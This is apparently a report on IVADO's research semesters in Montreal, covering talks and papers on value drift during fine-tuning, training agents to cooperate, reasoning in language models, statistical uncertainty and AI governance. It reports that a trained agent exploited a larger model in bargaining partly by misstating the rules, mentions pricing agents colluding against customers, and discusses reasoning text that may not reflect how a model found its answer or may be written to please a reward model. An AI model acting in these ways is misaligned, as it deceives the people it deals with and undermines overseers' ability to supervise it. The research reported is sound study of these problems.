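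The panel, "AI Agents: Slop or Substance?", brought together Bartolo, Henderson, Nissenbaum, Jacob Andreas of MIT and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran of Google. They began by trying to define both "agent" and "slop", and asked whether an agent that makes mistakes is slop or just at an early stage. They then discussed whether networks of agents might one day negotiate on people's behalf and whether people would trust them to, though Zambrano reports no conclusion from the panel.

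### Where a model's values come from

After a language model's initial training, developers usually train it further in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Reddy presented evidence that supervised fine-tuning usually shapes a model's values more than preference optimisation does. Many people at the workshop had expected the opposite, according to Zambrano.

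In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small models, with three to eight billion parameters, through both stages. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o then rated the degree to which each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these ratings and agreed with 92 per cent.

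The models' answers soon reflected the attitudes in their training examples. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, is 72 per cent neutral on the topics studied. Training the smallest model on it raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, almost all in the first 9 per cent of training. Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, is 67 per cent supportive. Training the same model on Alpaca made its answers 15 points more supportive of immigration and barely more neutral. Both collections were made to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political attitudes.

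Preference optimisation with two popular datasets then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as "minimal to no", which is a little too strong, since one method in their results made answers on immigration 18 points more supportive, a bigger change than Alpaca caused.

They suspected the data, because the better and worse answers in these datasets mostly differ in style and not in values. To test this, they wrote 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, and tried three training methods:

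- PPO, which penalises a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, left its values almost unchanged.
- DPO, which learns directly from the pairs, raised support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers agreed with the model's existing leaning. When they went against it, the model moved only part of the way.
- SimPO, which stops pushing once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin, raised support by 15 points.

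Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's values if the data favour a change and the method allows it. The lesson for developers is to check the values in their fine-tuning examples early. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 study of Google's Gemini that found a similar pattern for safety behaviour. Their own experiments measured what small models say about political topics, which may differ from what a large agent does when carrying out a task.

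### Training agents to cooperate

Courville's talk was about agents that work for different people. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does. But over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate get 30 points each, while two who always defect get 10.

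Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each agent on its own reward and tends to end in mutual defection. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, including Courville, change the training signal. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average. Their method, Advantage Alignment, replaces the agent's advantage A₁ with

A₁ + βγ × S × A₂

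A₂ is the other agent's advantage in the same round. S is the sum of the agent's own past advantages, with recent rounds counting more. β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is the discount on later rounds. If things have gone well for the agent, S is positive and training favours actions that help the other agent; if they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt the other agent.

The table applies the formula to the game above. Both players have so far chosen at random, which gives each an average of 2.25 points a round. There has been one earlier round, β is 1 and γ is 0.9. Cooperating now gives the agent 0.75 points less than its average and the other player 1.75 points more than its average. If the total is positive, training makes cooperation more likely.

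| Earlier round | Agent's advantage then | Ordinary signal for cooperating | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +0.75 | −0.75 | +1.06 | +0.31 |
| Only the agent defected | +2.75 | −0.75 | +3.90 | +3.15 |
| Only the other player defected | −2.25 | −0.75 | −3.19 | −3.94 |
| Both defected | −1.25 | −0.75 | −1.77 | −2.52 |

Ordinary training discourages cooperation in all four cases. With the extra term, the agent learns to copy the other player's last move. This strategy, called tit-for-tat, has long been known to do well in the repeated game, and Duque and colleagues found that their agents learned something close to it.

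*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a language model with seven billion parameters. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the model earned an average of 2.96 points a round with the extra term and 1.0 without it. In a bargaining game where players send each other messages, an agent with ordinary training learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, partly by misstating the rules. The same kind of agent learned to cooperate when it played against an opponent trained with Advantage Alignment.

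The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a different model, Olmo 3, broke down. Training also requires knowing the other agent's advantages, which rival companies are unlikely to share. In the bargaining game, the agents favored themselves over partners trained to cooperate unconditionally, earning 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1.

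Cooperation between agents can also harm everyone else, as when two shops' pricing agents learn not to undercut each other, at their customers' expense. Gauthier Gidel of Université de Montréal gave a talk titled "Cooperation and Collusion of Artificial Agents" just before Courville spoke.

### Recaps, recordings and papers

Ada Tur, an undergraduate in McGill's language research group, wrote a detailed recap of October, and Alejandra Zambrano of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, wrote one of November. IVADO gave registrants early access to the recordings.

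IVADO's page for the semester lists no resulting papers. *Progent*, *ShieldAgent*, *Mind2Web 2* and the original Advantage Alignment paper all first appeared before the bootcamp. The value-drift study and the work on cooperation between language models came out in October and November 2025, but both must have been well under way by August. Bhatia and colleagues thank R3AI's research clusters on language and safety for part of their funding but do not mention the semester. The acknowledgements in *Mind2Web 2* and the original Advantage Alignment paper do not mention it either.

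## 2026: reasoning, statistics and the governance of AI

IVADO held three thematic semesters in 2026, up from two in 2025 but short of the four a year it had promised. The first dealt with reasoning in people and machines, the second with the statistics behind AI, and the third with the rules that govern it.

### Reasoning, January to March

The reasoning semester ran in Montreal from 27 January to 13 March, with three workshops and no bootcamp. Guillaume Lajoie, a mathematician at Université de Montréal who works on AI and neuroscience, chaired a committee of six. According to IVADO's *Computational Ingredients of Reasoning*, the organisers worked in pairs:

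| Workshop | Dates | Organisers |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | 27 to 30 January | Taylor Webb and Dhanya Sridhar, Université de Montréal |
| Mechanisms in brains and AI | 24 to 27 February | Lajoie and Andrew Lampinen, Google DeepMind |
| Social reasoning | 10 to 13 March | Winnie Street, Google, and James Evans, University of Chicago |

The two long-term visitors were the philosopher Sari Kisilevsky of Queens College in New York, who was already spending the academic year in Montreal, and the computer scientist Jieyu Zhao of the University of Southern California. Both spoke in January. Eight of the 30 talks scheduled for January and February had a speaker joining by video, although IVADO discourages remote participation.

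### Do language models reason?

IVADO's *Cognitive Basis of Reasoning (in Minds and AI)* is about whether AI systems can reason with symbols and whether "reasoning" is the right word for what they do. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and Webb gave consecutive talks on the first afternoon and leaned toward opposite answers.

In his talk "Anthropomorphization Sins in Modern AI", Kambhampati argued that even the most advanced language models struggle to plan on their own, especially when a plan has many steps, as *Rethinking AI Reasoning through the Lens of Human Cognition* (Chua, 2026) reports. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, do better but still have trouble with unfamiliar problems. Kambhampati also questioned whether these steps describe how the model found its answer. The extra text may make answers more accurate by giving the model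 more room to compute.

Webb presented evidence from inside the models. His lab studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier words to use, and found three kinds that together work like a simple symbolic program. Suppose a model reads "dog lamp dog, pen cup pen, fox key" and has to supply the next word:

1. Abstraction heads represent the words by their roles, so that each complete group becomes A, B, A.
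2. Induction heads continue the pattern of roles, which gives A as the next one.
3. Retrieval heads find the word that has role A in the last group, "fox".

Nobody designed the networks to handle symbols, so they must have learned to in training. The lab found similar patterns in Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and in models that process both images and text.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound. Webb's evidence suggests that a model can separate a rule from the words it applies to, which it could not do by memorising phrases alone. It does not show that the model uses the same mechanism for a long plan, or that its written steps are accurate. Kambhampati's evidence is also limited, because small errors add up over a long plan. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and never corrects itself would complete 82 per cent of ten-step plans but only 13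 per cent of hundred-step plans. A better test would rename the objects in a plan without changing its length. If accuracy fell sharply, the model was probably relying on familiar words.

Noah Goodman and Ben Prystawski of Stanford offered an explanation of why writing out reasoning steps helps. They trained transformers on data from Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables influence one another, so they knew the correct probabilities. Writing out steps helped most when each training example contained only a small group of related variables.

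For example, a model's training data may include many texts about rain and wet roads, and about wet roads and late buses, but few about rain and late buses. Suppose the road is wet 90 per cent of the time when it rains, and a bus is late 50 per cent of the time on a wet road and 10 per cent on a dry one. The chance of a late bus in the rain is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 46 per cent. Considering the road first lets the model combine the two relationships it has learned. The steps are therefore useful, but Goodman found them less directed than human reasoning, in which people search for a solution and go back when they get stuck.

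Claire Stevenson of the University of Amsterdam reported that children and language models both rely heavily on copying when they solve analogies. Children grow out of this, so copying alone is weak evidence that a system will never reason.

In late 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models cannot sustain a long argument or can only repeat what they have read. The proofs do not settle Kambhampati's other question, whether a model's written steps reflect how it found its answer, because a proof can be correct even if they do not.

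### Reasoning and alignment

IVADO wanted the first two workshops to compare AI with biological reasoning and consider the implications for alignment and safety. The third was to address the safety of AI systems that take part in human discussions or mediate them. Sridhar also co-leads R3AI's working group on safe and aligned AI.

The most direct link in the January talks was the reliability of written reasoning, which people read to supervise a model. Ivan Titov, who had raised this problem at the October 2025 workshop, presented further evidence that a model may not reach a correct answer the way it says it did. One proposed remedy is to show the reasoning to the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. This could make the problem worse if the model being trained learns to write whatever reasoning scores well.

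Laura Ruis of MIT studied whether models can plan without writing anything down. Transformers her team trained from scratch did not develop this hidden planning on their own, but could learn it if their training included it. This is only partly reassuring, since large commercial models learn from far more varied data.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at UC Berkeley, proposed giving AI some of children's curiosity. Even four-year-olds form sophisticated ideas of cause and effect, and Gopnik's lab studies "empowerment" as a possible reason. An agent seeking empowerment tries to maximise the mutual information between its actions and their outcomes, which is how much the outcome reveals about the action. If a child flips a switch up and down equally often and a lamp always turns on and off with it, the mutual information is one bit, whereas a dead switch gives zero and the child moves on. Seeking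 empowerment is a good way to learn about the world, but in a very capable agent, a drive to control outcomes could become the kind of danger Yoshua Bengio warned about in 2025.

Zhao used "alignment" in a more social sense. According to Chua, Zhao found that models often reflect Western norms and adapt poorly to other cultures. Zhao's lab also has models negotiate and mediate with people in games, where the strategies that bring quick agreement do not necessarily keep the two sides aligned over time. The March workshop had a similar theme and was to cover argument, joint problem-solving and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think).

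### From behaviour to mechanisms

The February workshop was about how brains and neural networks produce reasoning. In January, Steven Piantadosi of UC Berkeley had suggested a way to connect brain activity to reasoning. A brain can be in an enormous number of states, but only some differences between them affect what the person does next. For any pattern of behaviour, there is one smallest set of states that can produce it, and a good theory maps brain activity onto that set. The parts of a turnstile, for example, can be in countless physical conditions, but "locked" and "unlocked" are enough to predict whether it will let someone through.

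IVADO's *Mechanistic Basis of Reasoning (in Brains and AI)* lists 15 talks on subjects ranging from memory in the hippocampus to the optimisation procedures that transformers learn to run internally. Sridhar's talk connected mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, with methods for finding causes in data. Naomi Saphra of Harvard asked when researchers can predict a model's behaviour at all. A panel on the second day discussed whether the field was on the right track.

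Raymond Chua, a doctoral student at McGill and Mila, wrote the first in a series of blog posts on the semester, a recap of the January workshop. IVADO published it on the day the February workshop began. Registrants had early access to recordings. IVADO's page for the semester lists no resulting papers.

### Statistics, May to August

The statistics semester ran from 4 May to 21 August. Its seven organisers, including Aurélie Labbe of HEC Montréal, an IVADO scientific co-director, all worked at Canadian universities. Four were based outside Quebec, in Alberta and Toronto. IVADO's *Statistical Foundations of AI* lists the Centre de recherches mathématiques and four regional branches of the Canadian Statistical Sciences Institute among the sponsors. The student fee for each workshop rose from $40 with tax to $70 before tax, and companies outside IVADO's membership paid $980 per researcher.

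The bootcamp from 4 to 8 May, which filled up, taught statisticians to use AI tools such as language models and reinforcement learning, and to examine the assumptions behind them. IVADO's *Statistical Insights into Modern AI Systems* includes sessions on agents that keep logs for auditors and on the difference between predicting an event and knowing its cause.

Bei Jiang and Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta organised the workshop on trustworthy AI, held from 11 to 15 May. IVADO justified it by arguing that developers mostly judge models by their scores on standard tests, while a hospital or a bank needs to know how often a model will be wrong and whether it will still work when its users change. IVADO's *Statistics in Trustworthy AI* promised methods with provable guarantees on matters such as error rates, privacy and fairness.

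### What uncertainty means to a statistician

A model's confidence is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. Statisticians also want to know how much of a model's uncertainty comes from the case itself and how much from gaps in what the model has learned.

Bayesian deep learning, one of the topics at IVADO's *Uncertainty in AI* workshop (8 to 11 June), separates the two. Ordinary training produces one set of values for a network's internal settings, while a Bayesian method keeps many plausible sets, weights them by how well they fit the data, and compares their predictions. Bengio's Scientist AI weights theories in a similar way.

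In the following invented example, three equally plausible networks each estimate the probability that a scan shows a tumour. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The average of this variance over the three networks measures the uncertainty in the case itself, and the variance of their estimates measures the uncertainty about which network is right.

| | Estimates | Average | Doubt in the case | Doubt about the model |
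|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Scan B | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.107 |

Both scans average 50 per cent, but they call for different responses. Scan A is ambiguous to all the networks, so the patient may need a different test. Their predictions for scan B differ, and more training data from similar scans might resolve the disagreement. However, a large network has far too many possible settings for an exact calculation, so researchers have to approximate it. The plausible networks may also all make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

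The semester closed on 20 and 21 August with a symposium on biomedical data, whose subjects included genomics, medical imaging and drug development. IVADO organised it with the Centre de recherches mathématiques as part of the centre's semester on mathematics for health. IVADO's *AI Meets Statistics* lists conformal inference as the first day's theme. This method uses a model's past errors to calculate a range around its next prediction.

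Suppose a hospital compares a model's predictions of how long 99 patients would stay with how long they actually stayed. The 90th smallest error is four days. If the model predicts ten days for a new patient, the hospital gives a range of six to 14 days. The new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the range has at least a 90 per cent chance of including the actual stay.

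The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model gives wide ranges. But it requires new patients to resemble the earlier ones, and it applies only on average. If nine in ten patients are adults, the ranges could be right for 90 per cent of patients overall while being right for 95 per cent of adults and only 45 per cent of children. A hospital that treats both would have to check each group separately.

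### Governance, August to October

The governance semester opened in Montreal on 24 August, three days after the symposium, and ended in Quebec City on 23 October. IVADO organised it with AISSAI, the "AI for science, science for AI" centre of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. IVADO's *The Governance of AI* lists three organisers from Quebec and three from France, with Véronique Guèvremont, a law professor at Université Laval, as chair. The semester's events offered simultaneous translation between French and English, whereas the other two semesters of 2026 were in English only.

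The workshop of 24 to 27 August compared laws, international agreements and company charters, and examined how they work together. IVADO's *Governing AI* calls the combination a "legal tangle". Pierre Larouche of Université de Montréal and Margo Bernelin of the CNRS organised the workshop.

The programme began with geopolitics, including China's strategy and a possible alliance of middle powers. It then turned to laws written for AI, such as the European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. The third day was about older areas of law, which can affect AI more than the new laws do. A government can set conditions when it buys software, for example, without passing an AI law. The last day covered international initiatives and companies' internal policies.

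A stricter rule at one level can defeat the purpose of a rule at another, as fairness testing shows. A company that wants to check whether its hiring software treats ethnic groups equally needs to know applicants' ethnicity, but European data protection law restricts the use of such information. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. But if the company's own charter forbids it to collect data on ethnicity, it cannot use that exception without breaking the charter.

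Rules can also strengthen one another. A company charter is usually voluntary, but a court may treat a failure to follow it as a sign of negligence. Nicolas Vermeys of Université de Montréal was due to speak on civil liability as a tool for governing AI, and Maroussia Lévesque of Queen's University on how a company's structure affects AI governance.

### Sectors and values

The workshop of 14 to 17 September spent one day each on the media, the arts, justice and social services, and health. IVADO's *Adapting AI Governance to Sector-Specific Challenges* names Colette Brin of Université Laval and Sonia Desmoulin of the CNRS as organisers. General principles such as transparency can mean different things in these fields. A newspaper might be transparent by labelling an article that AI wrote, but someone who loses a benefit because of an AI system needs reasons they can challenge.

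A one-day conference on 18 September was meant to produce recommendations for interdisciplinary work. IVADO planned to present a CNRS glossary of misunderstandings between disciplines. "Bias" would be an obvious candidate, since lawyers often use it to mean unfair treatment and statisticians often use it to mean a systematic error in an estimate.

The third workshop, from 19 to 22 October, was about the values that AI systems carry and those they should promote. Guèvremont and Antoine Henry of the University of Lille organised it in Quebec City with Obvia, a Quebec observatory on AI's effects on society. IVADO's *Putting AI to Work to Promote Certain Values* includes a talk by Henry on a fairness score for systems that recommend cultural works. Alison Gillwald of the University of Cape Town proposed to address the unequal distribution of AI's harms and benefits through social and collective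 rights and *ubuntu*, a southern African ethic in which people depend on one another.

Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher at McGill, was to give a talk called "Why the Value-Alignment Approach is Misguided", although the programme funds a research cluster on alignment. Zhao's findings on Western norms show one difficulty with that approach, which is that developers have to decide whose values to use. A company training a model usually makes that decision itself, without the procedures that legislatures and courts have for settling disagreements over values.

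The closing conference on 23 October was to review the whole semester's work. In early December, IVADO's pages on the September and October workshops had no recap or conclusions, so the programmes remain the main record of what the speakers discussed.

### Plans for 2027 and 2028

IVADO does not appear to have announced any themes for 2027 or 2028. It planned to finish reviewing the 2028 proposals in May 2026, so it may already have chosen the 2028 themes.

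A semester in January 2027 looks unlikely, because registration opened four months before the first workshop of the reasoning semester and three months before that of the statistics semester. But registration for the governance semester opened only about ten weeks ahead, so IVADO could still announce a semester for the spring.
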